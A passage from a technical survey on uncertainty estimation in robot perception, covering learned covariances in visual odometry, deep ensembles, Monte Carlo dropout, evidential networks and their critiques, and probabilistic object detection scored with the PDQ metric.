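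The benefit was less consistent on EuRoC, a set of indoor drone flights. Using the uncertainty barely changed the depth error in the sequence tested (0.370 m to 0.368 m). It lowered the mean trajectory error from 0.29 m to 0.25 m, while adding the network's predicted motion instead of the uncertainty lowered it to 0.11 m. D3VO learns uncertainty only for pixel brightness and uses a constant diagonal covariance for the predicted motion between frames.

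*MAC-VO* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts errors in physical units. Its network matches points between images from a stereo camera and outputs a variance for each match. The system discards points whose uncertainty is more than 1.5 times the median for the image. In one KITTI drive, this removed every candidate point on a moving vehicle. It then converts the remaining variances into a three-dimensional covariance for each point, including the covariances between directions, and weights the points accordingly.

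They tested the parts separately on difficult simulated flights from the TartanAir v2 data set:

| Version | Translation error per frame |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.014 m |
| Random choice of points | 0.019 m |
| Covariances rescaled within each image | 0.020 m |
| Diagonal covariances only | 0.046 m |
| Same covariance for every point | 0.068 m |
| Same covariance and random points | 0.074 m |

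Weighting the points mattered more than choosing them, and dropping the off-diagonal covariance terms more than tripled the error. Qiu and colleagues trained the covariance output only on simulated images, yet on EuRoC their system matched the translation error of DROID-SLAM, a leading system that optimises over many frames. Their system ran slowly, at about two frames per second on a desktop graphics card, while a faster version reached 10.5 with about 70% of the performance.

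Other researchers obtain covariances without a variance head. *On Designing Consistent Covariance Recovery from a Deep Learning Visual Odometry Engine* (2024) extracts them from an optimisation layer inside an already trained network. *Statistical Uncertainty Learning for Robust Visual-Inertial State Estimation* (2025) measures how much a landmark's calculated position varies between viewpoints.

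The successor to MAC-VO combines the camera with an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. Fei, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MAC-I²*, calculate the covariance of the whole pose from the covariances $\Sigma_i$ of the matched points:

$$\Sigma_{\text{pose}} \approx \Big(\sum_i J_i^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}J_i\Big)^{-1},$$

where $J_i$ describes how a small camera movement changes the mismatch at point $i$. Each point adds information, so the pose covariance shrinks as the number of points grows. The sum treats the points' errors as independent. If half the points lie on a bus that is pulling away, their errors are shared, but the formula still counts each point as separate evidence unless the network has raised its variance. Rabiee and Biswas make a related criticism of calculated covariances in general: they assume correct matches, so in practice they are often only a weak lower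 bound on the uncertainty.

On EuRoC, the predicted pose uncertainty closely followed the average error. The inertial covariance was harder to get right because it tended to be overconfident on sequences absent from training. Fei and colleagues corrected this by adjusting the uncertainty part of the model on recordings held out from the rest of training.

They tested the system on start-up, when it must estimate the direction of gravity and its own velocity from 2.5 seconds of data. It succeeded on 99.9% of the EuRoC segments. On VBR, a harder set with large and crowded scenes, it ran without the learned inertial model and succeeded on 80%, compared with 56% for the best older system. The learned covariances explain only part of the improvement. On EuRoC, the mean velocity error was 0.031 m/s for the best older system, 0.021 m/s for the new one with both covariances replaced by identity matrices,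 and 0.018 m/s for the full version. Using the learned covariance for the inertial sensor alone raised the error to 0.053 m/s because it gave the two sensors the wrong relative weights.

All three odometry projects evaluate their uncertainties mainly by the accuracy of the resulting motion estimates. This doesn't show whether a monitor could rely on those uncertainties, because a covariance can improve the average trajectory and still be small during a rare, large error.

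### Turning a standard deviation into a failure probability

A monitor needs the probability that the error exceeds the tolerance $\tau$. If the errors are Gaussian and centred on zero, this is

$$P(|e|>\tau) = 2\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{\tau}{\hat\sigma}\right)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. With a standard deviation of 0.4 m and the delivery robot's tolerance of 1 m, the limit is 2.5 standard deviations away and the failure probability is about 1.2%. A *Student distribution* with 3 degrees of freedom has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common. With the same variance, it gives about 2.3%.

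| Standard deviation | Gaussian | Laplace | Student, 3 degrees of freedom | Upper limit for any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 0.00006% | 0.08% | 0.32% | 4% |
| 0.4 m | 1.2% | 2.9% | 2.3% | 16% |
| 0.8 m | 21% | 17% | 12% | 64% |

The last column uses Chebyshev's inequality, by which the probability is at most $\hat\sigma^2/\tau^2$ if the variance is correct and the errors average zero.

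The shape of the distribution matters most when the network is confident. At a predicted standard deviation of 0.2 m, the Student distribution gives a failure probability more than 5,000 times higher than the Gaussian. A monitor raises no alarm on these images, so assuming the wrong distribution can leave most of the undetected failures out of the estimate. At 0.8 m, the Gaussian gives the higher probability, because the heavier-tailed distributions also have more errors close to zero.

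For a given distribution shape, a larger standard deviation means a higher failure probability. The choice of shape therefore affects where to put the threshold but not how the monitor ranks images. If the delivery robot should stop whenever the failure probability exceeds 1%, the threshold should be a standard deviation of 0.39 m under the Gaussian assumption and 0.30 m under the Student one.

If a position estimate has a full covariance matrix $\Sigma$, its variance along a unit vector $u$ is $u^\top\Sigma u$. A robot approaching a wall can therefore set $u$ perpendicular to the wall and ignore errors parallel to it.

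### Why a predicted variance is not a bound

A perception contract needs a bound on the error, whereas a variance is an average of squared errors. Suppose the network cannot distinguish between 100 images, and its estimate is exactly right for 99 of them and wrong by 4 m for the other. The mean squared error is 16/100 = 0.16 m², so a standard deviation of 0.4 m is correct for the group, even though one error is ten times as large.

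Even a perfect variance gives limited information about the error on a single image. In a simulation by Nix and Weigend, the true standard deviation had a correlation of only 0.58 with the size of the actual errors, because a noisy input can still produce a small error by chance. The network's predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.55, close to that limit.

It did less well on real laser measurements. On the training data, 94.9% of errors fell within two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected from a Gaussian distribution. On new data from the same laser, only 88.0% did, so 12% of errors fell outside that range, compared with the 4.6% an engineer relying on the Gaussian figure would have expected.

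The predicted variance also does not reliably increase when the network has less training data or is given unfamiliar images. Kendall and Gal trained one depth network on all of Make3D and another on a quarter of it. The second network's root-mean-square error was 49% larger, but its average predicted variance was only 4% higher. When they gave the fully trained network indoor photographs, unlike anything in its training set, the average variance fell slightly, from 0.485 to 0.461. The network had learned how noisy its training images were, but its training did not require it to predict a high variance on unfamiliar ones.

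The network also predicts the variance, so the variance and the distance can both be wrong on the same image. If the delivery robot's network overlooks a thin chain and measures the wall behind it, it may output 7 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m, which is a reasonable answer for the wall. Smaller errors also matter. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 0.4 m when the correct value is 0.8 m, the failure probability under the Gaussian assumption is 21% rather than 1.2%. Engineers can widen the intervals using held-out data, for example with conformal methods, but the usual guarantee again holds only on average over inputs like the held-out ones.

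## Ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and evidential networks as error proxies

When a single network outputs both a distance and its variance, both can be wrong on the same image. One response is to compare distance estimates from several networks. If one network puts a bollard at 2 m and another at 5 m, at least one is wrong by more than the delivery robot's 1 m tolerance, and the robot can detect this without knowing the true distance. Deep ensembles compare separately trained networks, and Monte Carlo dropout compares random variations of one network. Evidential networks are designed to provide similar information from a single pass through one network.

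### Training several networks

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell set out the standard recipe for a *deep ensemble* in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016). Every member has the same design and, for a task like distance estimation, outputs a mean and a variance learned with the Gaussian loss. The members differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training examples, which is enough to produce different networks. Training each network on its own random sample of the data, as a random forest does with its trees, made the networks worse. A sample drawn with replacement contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, and deep networks benefit from more data. The recommended default is five members.

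When an image arrives, each of the $M$ members outputs an estimate $\hat d_m$ and a variance $\hat\sigma_m^2$. The robot acts on the average estimate $\bar d$, so the primary network is now the whole ensemble. The ensemble's variance is

$$\hat\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat\sigma_m^2}_{\text{average predicted variance}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\hat d_m-\bar d)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

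The ensemble's total variance is the variance of a number drawn from the Gaussian distribution of a randomly chosen member. If five members output 3.1, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.7 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the average predicted variance is 0.09 m² and the variance between their outputs is 0.04 m². The total is 0.13 m², or a standard deviation of 0.36 m. Researchers usually treat the average predicted variance as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between outputs as epistemic uncertainty.

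Some engineers skip the variance outputs and use only the disagreement between networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with five networks fitted to 20 noisy points on a curve, and it gave worse uncertainty estimates than learning the variance did.

For classification, the ensemble averages the members' class probabilities. In one test, the researchers trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, for which every answer is wrong. Adding members made the ensemble more uncertain about the letters. However, the members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1.

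### Dropping units at random

*Dropout* is a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal units to zero for each example, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on. In *Monte Carlo dropout*, the network processes the same image $T$ times, with a new random selection of units dropped each time. The average of the $T$ outputs is the estimate, and the variance is

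$$\hat\sigma^2 \approx \frac{1}{\tau} + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat d_t^{\,2} - \Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat d_t\Big)^2.$$

The last two terms together measure the disagreement among the passes. The first is a noise level that is the same for every image and depends on the dropout rate, the size of the training set and other settings. Kendall and Gal later combined dropout with a predicted variance, which lets the noise term vary between images and gives the same two-part sum as for an ensemble.

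Gal and Ghahramani showed mathematically that training with dropout approximates averaging over a deep version of the Gaussian process, so any network already trained with dropout can provide an uncertainty estimate without retraining. Rabiee and Biswas point out that the approximation is limited because the average counts every random variation of the network equally, however well it fits the data.

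The dropout rate also affects the result directly. Suppose the last layer of the delivery robot's network adds up contributions from 100 units, each worth 0.034 m, to get 3.4 m. Dropping 10% of those units at random, and scaling up the rest to compensate, gives a standard deviation of 0.11 m. Dropping half gives 0.34 m with the same weights, though training at a different rate would change the weights too. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues make the related objection that a true Bayesian average has to depend on the training data, so a dropout rate fixed in advance can't be expected to produce one. They prefer to think of dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights.

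In their tests, separately trained networks did better than dropout with the same number of passes. Dropout remained highly confident about some of the letters shown to the digit classifier. Feng, Durner and colleagues (2022), in *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, used a more elaborate form of dropout, with learned rates, to classify objects in colour images. The improved uncertainty estimates helped them combine the classifier's output with information about the surroundings and adapt the classifier to a new setting with less hand labelling.

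### Time and memory

| Method | Networks to train | Sets of weights to store | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance head | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, five passes | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one pass takes 20 ms and the robot's computer can run only one at a time, five passes take 100 ms. A delivery robot at walking pace covers about 14 cm in that time, but a car at 30 m/s covers 3 m. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, so dropout takes no longer than usual, but this requires spare computing capacity and memory for the intermediate results of every pass. Rabiee and Biswas consider the extra time and memory a particular problem for the large networks robots need, and give this as one reason to train a separate error predictor instead.

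The benefit of extra ensemble members also shrinks quickly. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), a study of industrial image classification, cites the original experiments for the rule of thumb that five members help a lot and more than ten add little.

### Mistakes that all members share

A simple identity shows how disagreement is related to error. Let $d$ be the true distance. Each member's error is the sum of its difference from the average and the average's own error:

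$$\hat d_m - d = (\hat d_m-\bar d) + (\bar d-d).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the members gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat d_m-d)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat d_m-\bar d)^2 + 2(\bar d-d)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat d_m-\bar d) + (\bar d-d)^2.$$

The differences from an average always add up to zero, so the middle term vanishes:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat d_m-d)^2}_{\text{average squared member error}} = \underbrace{(\bar d-d)^2}_{\text{squared error of the mean}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\hat d_m-\bar d)^2}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

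The robot can compute only the last term. The squared error of the mean, which a monitor is supposed to detect, depends on the unknown true distance and can take any value for a given amount of disagreement. The table shows three sets of readings for an obstacle 10 m away.

| Readings | Error of the mean | Disagreement (standard deviation) | Average squared member error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.9, 14.0, 14.1 m | 4 m | 0.08 m | 16.01 m² |
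| 6, 10, 14 m | 0 m | 3.27 m | 10.67 m² |
| 10, 14, 18 m | 4 m | 3.27 m | 26.67 m² |

In the first row, the members almost agree, so a monitor based on disagreement would raise no alarm. Yet their average is wrong by 4 m, about 49 times the disagreement. In the second row, the monitor would raise a false alarm.

Disagreement is a useful error proxy only if the members tend to make different mistakes. Suppose that each member's error averages zero over many images and has a variance of $s^2$, and that the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. On average, the squared error of the mean is then

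$$s^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

and the disagreement is

$$s^2(1-\rho)\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

For five members that are each typically wrong by 1 m, this gives:

| Correlation between members' errors | Typical error of the mean | Typical disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 m | 0.89 m |
| 0.5 | 0.77 m | 0.63 m |
| 0.9 | 0.96 m | 0.28 m |

With independent errors, the disagreement is about twice the actual error, while at a correlation of 0.9 it is less than a third. Adding members doesn't solve this, because the squared error of the mean never falls below $\rho s^2$. The correlation probably also varies between images, so an engineer couldn't just measure it once and rescale the disagreement. The delivery robot's networks all learned from the same streets, so their remaining errors on an ordinary bollard may be largely random, but when they see a thin chain that was missing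 from all their training data, they may all measure the distance to the wall behind it.

### How similar the members' errors are

The identity also holds for the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the predicted class probabilities and the correct answer. Published Brier scores can therefore be used to estimate how much of the members' error their disagreement captures. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Going from one network to ten lowered the Brier score from 0.317 × 10⁻³ to 0.275 × 10⁻³. Disagreement thus accounted for about 13% of the members' average squared error, and the other 87% remained in the ensemble's prediction. Part of that 87% is unavoidable, because even ideal probabilities would have a Brier score above zero on ambiguous photographs.

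A single network misclassified 22.2% of the photographs, an ensemble of five misclassified 19.1%, and an ensemble of ten misclassified 18.7%. If the networks had made independent mistakes, averaging ten networks would have eliminated almost all the errors.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, asked whether disagreement among an ensemble's members provides anything that a single larger network could not. They first compared familiar photographs with ones from other collections, on which networks do worse. The members disagreed more on the unfamiliar photographs, as expected, but each member was also less certain about them. Among photographs on which the members had the same average uncertainty, they disagreed almost equally on familiar and unfamiliar ones. Any difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.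 Disagreement was therefore little help in identifying unfamiliar photographs beyond what could be learned from the members' own probabilities.

This is a problem for the usual reading of disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian averaging produces more disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, even after allowing for noise, but their deep ensembles did not have this property.

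They then compared an ensemble of four small networks with one larger network that had the same Brier score, 0.084 on familiar photographs and 0.210 on a new set. Both improved on a single small network, largely on the same photographs, and their image-by-image improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the familiar set and 0.76 on the new one. By the identity, the disagreement on a photograph equals the average improvement from using the ensemble instead of a single member. (The paper prints this equation with the sign reversed.) Disagreement therefore tends to be high on images that a larger network would also handle better. This is useful, but it does not identify the images that the ensemble and the larger network would both get wrong.

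For single networks, accuracy on familiar images largely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Abe and colleagues found that ensembles follow the same relationship, including ensembles of different architectures and those created by dropout. They still recommend ensembles as a simple and dependable way to improve a network, since training one larger network to match an ensemble can be difficult. But they warn against using disagreement among an ensemble's members to measure uncertainty when the correct answer is unavailable, as it usually is for a robot.

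Their experiments compared familiar and unfamiliar photographs rather than correct and incorrect outputs, and did not include depth estimation. Disagreement could predict errors on some robot tasks better than these results suggest. Training set size may also matter, as it did when Li and colleagues averaged over a classifier's last layer.

### Evidence for each class

When an ordinary classifier gives equal probabilities to three classes, the probabilities alone do not show whether the image is truly ambiguous or unlike anything in the training data. On an unfamiliar image, the classifier may also give a wrong class a high probability. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, tried to separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity within a single network. Their network outputs an amount of *evidence* $e_k \ge 0$ for each of $K$ classes.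 The evidence sets the parameters of a *Dirichlet distribution*, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k+1,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k,\qquad \hat p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{K}{S}.$$

Here $\hat p_k$ is the expected probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates. Suppose the delivery robot's classifier distinguishes between a pedestrian, a bollard and a clear path:

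| Evidence | $S$ | Expected probabilities | Uncertainty $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 93 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.03 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 5 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.60 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 30 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities but very different uncertainties. The first is meant for an unfamiliar image, and the second for a familiar kind of image in which the classes are hard to tell apart.

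The network needs only a different final layer, one that produces non-negative numbers. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k-\hat p_k)^2+\frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL},$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the expected probabilities, and the second is the variance of the Dirichlet distribution. The last term is a *regulariser*, an extra penalty that steers training. It ignores the evidence for the correct class and measures how far the remaining evidence is from zero, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. Its weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten rounds of training, so that the network does not settle on zero evidence too early.

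Sensoy and colleagues gradually rotated an image of a handwritten 1. A standard network classified it as a 2 at rotations of 60 to 100 degrees and as a 5 at 110 to 130 degrees, assigning the label a high probability in both cases. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

### Evidence for a distance

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to continuous quantities. They assume that the true value comes from a Gaussian distribution whose mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ are both unknown. The network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a distribution over possible values of $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. From these it follows that

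$$\text{estimate}=\gamma,\qquad \text{aleatoric variance}=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1},\qquad \text{epistemic variance}=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ acts as a count of imaginary earlier measurements of the mean. If the delivery robot's network outputs $\gamma=3.4$ m, $\nu=4$, $\alpha=3$ and $\beta=0.18$ m², the aleatoric variance is 0.09 m² (a standard deviation of 0.3 m). Dividing this by $\nu$ gives an epistemic variance of 0.0225 m² (a standard deviation of 0.15 m).

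To train the network, Amini and colleagues average over all possible means and variances, which leaves a Student distribution for the measured distance. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of that distribution plus a regulariser:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln \mathrm{St}\!\left(d;\ \gamma,\ \frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu\alpha},\ 2\alpha\right)+\lambda\,|d-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

The arguments after $d$ are the centre, the squared width and the degrees of freedom. The regulariser penalises evidence in proportion to the error, so the network should learn to output little evidence where it is often wrong. The weight $\lambda$ has to be tuned, because the uncertainty is too low when $\lambda$ is zero and too high when it is large.

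On small benchmark problems, one evaluation of the evidential network took about 1 ms, compared with about 3 ms or more for dropout or an ensemble with five passes running in parallel. On depth estimation from indoor photographs, Amini and colleagues checked how often the true depth fell within predicted intervals. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for the ensemble and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential network was trained only on indoor scenes, and its uncertainty rose when they showed it outdoor driving scenes.

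### Whether the loss determines epistemic uncertainty

These results are puzzling because training data contain class labels or distances but no correct values for epistemic uncertainty. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, argue that no such values exist, since epistemic uncertainty describes the state of the learner rather than the data. In their example, a learner estimating a coin's unknown probability of heads should be very uncertain after two tosses and almost sure after a million.

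The evidential loss does not produce this behaviour by itself. Suppose half of the tosses are heads, and consider the classification loss above without its regulariser. With both expected probabilities at 50%, the average loss is

$$0.5+\frac{0.5}{S+1}.$$

The loss is 0.667 with no evidence ($S=2$), 0.545 with $S=10$ and 0.5005 with $S=1{,}000$. Minimizing it requires infinite evidence, even after only two tosses. Bengs and colleagues prove that this happens for a wide class of losses, including the most common ones.

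The regulariser prevents the collapse to complete certainty, but then its weight determines the uncertainty. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and found the distribution with the lowest loss for each of several weights. The table shows the entropy of each distribution, which ranges from 0 for complete certainty to about 10 for complete ignorance.

| Weight $\lambda$ | 10 tosses | 100 tosses | 10,000 tosses | 100,000 tosses |
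|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

With the three larger weights, uncertainty falls as data accumulate, as it should. But 100 tosses with a weight of 0.1 give the same uncertainty as 10,000 tosses with a weight of 10. The uncertainty therefore doesn't show how much the learner has learned unless the weight is also known, and the data don't determine the right weight. Bengs and colleagues also prove that too small a weight makes the uncertainty vanish too early and too large a weight keeps it from ever vanishing, though their proofs don't rule out a workable range in between.

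Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a more specific fault in the regression method. The Student distribution depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through the combination $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$, so different pairs fit the data equally well. Consider two possible outputs for the delivery robot, both with $\gamma=3.4$ m and $\alpha=3$:

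| | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| $\nu$ | 4 | 0.25 |
| $\beta$ | 0.18 m² | 0.045 m² |
| Squared width of the Student distribution | 0.075 m² | 0.075 m² |
| Aleatoric standard deviation | 0.30 m | 0.15 m |
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0.15 m | 0.30 m |

Both give the same predicted distribution of distances, so no set of measured distances could favour one over the other, yet their aleatoric and epistemic values are swapped. The regulariser favours the one with the smaller $\nu$ whenever there is any error, which is not evidence that its split is correct. $\nu$ can also shrink towards zero without making the fit worse, and in that limit all the uncertainty is epistemic, whatever the data.

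Meinert and colleagues attribute the good results to training stopping before it reaches this limit. The regulariser pushes $\nu$ down fastest where errors are large, which is mostly in the first rounds of training. The final value of $\nu$ therefore mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each part of the data. This value is a plausible sign of difficulty, but it has no standard statistical meaning. In a test where the noise had a standard deviation of 3 everywhere, the formula for aleatoric uncertainty gave a peaked curve with a maximum of about 0.7.

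Later critics generalised these results. In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues compare the predicted distribution with a reference distribution, which describes roughly how much the prediction would vary if one retrained the network on new data sets of the same size. They conclude that evidential methods do not match this reference for classification, regression or counts. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) finds that the epistemic uncertainty these methods learn does not disappear even with unlimited data.

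Difficult examples also lose influence during the training of evidential regression networks, as they do with the Gaussian loss. According to *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), the gradient approaches zero on examples for which the network outputs very high uncertainty, so the network stops learning from them. The paper proposes an additional regulariser to restore the gradient.

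### Ranking errors without a meaningful scale

A monitor may not need uncertainty scores with a statistical meaning. Multiplying every score by ten keeps the images in the same order, and multiplying the threshold by ten as well produces the same alarms. Jürgens and colleagues acknowledge that tasks such as detecting unfamiliar inputs need only relative scores. Meinert and colleagues also acknowledge that the exact value matters less if the response to high uncertainty is to reject the output and fall back on a human supervisor, and they consider evidential regression "still highly valuable" as a heuristic. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* also accepts that these methods can be useful in practice.

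This defence works for a robot that stops or calls an operator whenever a score is high, but not for one that uses the score as a variance in a Kalman filter or as a failure probability in a decision rule, because both uses require a correctly scaled score.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) partly defends the scale itself, describing the high uncertainty of evidential classifiers away from the training data as an intentional design choice that results from the Dirichlet distribution and the regulariser. A cautious default is reasonable for a robot, but the regulariser in the original method acts only on training examples. It can teach a network to output little evidence for the wrong classes on those images, but the evidence on a new kind of image depends on how the network extrapolates.

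Even if the scores rank images well, the evidential outputs may not be the reason. Meinert and colleagues repeated the indoor depth experiment and found that the epistemic score was nearly the same as the width of the Student distribution, which is closer to an estimate of noise. Using $1/\sqrt{\nu}$ instead, which isolates the evidence, was less helpful. They also trained an ordinary network with a variance head, and with longer training its standard deviation became better at separating indoor from outdoor images but less well calibrated. Kendall and Gal's test on indoor photographs showed that a variance head does not always behave this way.

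An engineer considering an evidential network should therefore compare it with a plain variance head, dropout and an ensemble, using failures on the robot's own task. That comparison requires labelled failures, even though training an error proxy does not.

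## Spatial uncertainty in object detection

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. It can classify an object correctly but locate it inaccurately. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the distance to a pedestrian from the height of the box. Its camera has a focal length of 600 pixels, so a person 1.7 m tall and 6 m away appears 170 pixels tall. If the box leaves out the lowest 40 pixels, the robot calculates a distance of 600 × 1.7/130 = 7.8 m. The error exceeds the 1 m tolerance, even if the detector correctly classifies the pedestrian with 97% confidence.

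In *Probabilistic Object Detection*, Hall, Dayoub and colleagues (2018) scored detectors separately on classification and box placement, using COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. With low-confidence boxes removed, YOLOv3 gave the correct class an average probability of 95.8%, the highest of any detector tested, but its score for box placement was the lowest, at 6.2%.

### Boxes with uncertain corners

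Hall and colleagues define a *probabilistic box* as one whose top-left corner $(u_0, v_0)$ and bottom-right corner $(u_1, v_1)$ each follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with its own covariance matrix. A pixel $(u,v)$ is inside the box if the first corner lies above and to the left of it and the second lies below and to the right:

$$P(u,v)=\Pr(u_0\le u,\ v_0\le v)\cdot\Pr(u_1\ge u,\ v_1\ge v).$$

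This probability is close to 1 in the middle of a large box and falls gradually across an uncertain edge.

A variance head can output the covariances directly. *Estimating and Evaluating Regression Predictive Uncertainty in Deep Object Detectors* (Harakeh and Waslander, 2021) adds a head that outputs the ten numbers of a triangular matrix $L$, so that $LL^\top$ is always a valid covariance matrix for the four box coordinates.

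Dropout and ensembles need an extra step because every pass produces its own list of boxes, and the software must work out which boxes show the same object. In *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions*, Miller, Nicholson and colleagues (2017) compared boxes by *intersection over union* (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For one image, they sorted 393 boxes from 42 passes into 29 groups. The mean of each group is the final box, and the covariance of the group's box coordinates is the spatial uncertainty.

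The original method put boxes in the same group only if their IoU was at least 0.95, because a threshold of 0.8 often merged boxes around different objects. But a strict threshold also hides disagreement. If two boxes 100 pixels wide differ only by a 3-pixel sideways shift, their IoU is 97/103 = 0.94, so they go into different groups and neither group's variance reflects the shift. *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection* (Miller, Dayoub and colleagues, 2018) found that the grouping method substantially affects how well uncertainty separates correct from incorrect detections. On familiar classes, the separation error was 22.2% with the original method and 20.1% with one that assigned at most one box per pass to each group.

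Hall and colleagues avoided repeated passes by calculating covariances from the boxes a detector would otherwise discard. A detector normally proposes many overlapping boxes and keeps only the most confident one.

### The probability-based detection quality measure

To score such boxes, Hall and colleagues introduced *probability-based detection quality* (PDQ). It starts with two losses for each pair of a detection and a real object. The foreground loss averages $-\ln P$ over the object's $N$ pixels, and so penalises a box that leaves out part of the object. The background loss adds up $-\ln(1-P)$ over the detection's pixels outside the true bounding box and divides by $N$. The *spatial quality* is

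$$Q_S=\exp\big(-(L_{\text{foreground}}+L_{\text{background}})\big).$$

Suppose an object fills a true box 40 pixels wide, and the detector places the left edge 4 pixels too far to the right. The other three edges are exact and certain. The table gives the spatial quality for two covariances of the top-left corner, and for a conventional box with no uncertainty.

| Standard deviation of the left edge | Edge 4 pixels off | Edge exactly right |
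|---|---|---|
| None (conventional box) | 4% | 100% |
| 1 pixel | 64% | 98% |
| 4 pixels | 84% | 91% |

The conventional box scores 4% because it gives the four missing columns of pixels almost no chance of belonging to the object. Hall and colleagues set that chance to $10^{-14}$ to avoid an infinite loss. A standard deviation of 4 pixels greatly raises the misplaced box's score but lowers a correctly placed box's score by 9 points.

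The *label quality* $Q_L$ is the probability the detector gives to the correct class. The score for a pair is the geometric mean of its spatial and label qualities, $\sqrt{Q_S Q_L}$, which is zero if either quality is zero. With a label quality of 90%, the misplaced box scores 0.76 with the smaller covariance and 0.87 with the larger one. PDQ then pairs each detection with at most one object to maximise the total score in the image, and divides that total by the total number of matched pairs, missed objects and false detections. If the image also contains one missed pedestrian and two false boxes, the better score of 0.87 becomes 0.87/4 = 0.22.

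On COCO, the covariances from discarded boxes raised the PDQ of a Faster R-CNN detector from 11.9% to 28.4%. The detector's mean average precision (mAP), the usual measure of detection accuracy, fell from 37.4% to 35.5%.

A detector can raise its PDQ by overstating its confidence, because PDQ is not a *proper* scoring rule, one for which reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score. Suppose a detector chooses between two classes, is right 90% of the time and places its boxes perfectly. If it reports 90% confidence, its average pair score is $0.9\sqrt{0.9}+0.1\sqrt{0.1}=0.885$. If it reports 99%, the average rises to 0.905. Harakeh and Waslander note that entrants in a 2019 challenge raised their scores by replacing class probabilities with complete certainty. One entry, *A Mask-RCNN Baseline for Probabilistic Object Detection* (2019), acknowledges that its post-processing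 raises the score without solving the underlying problem.

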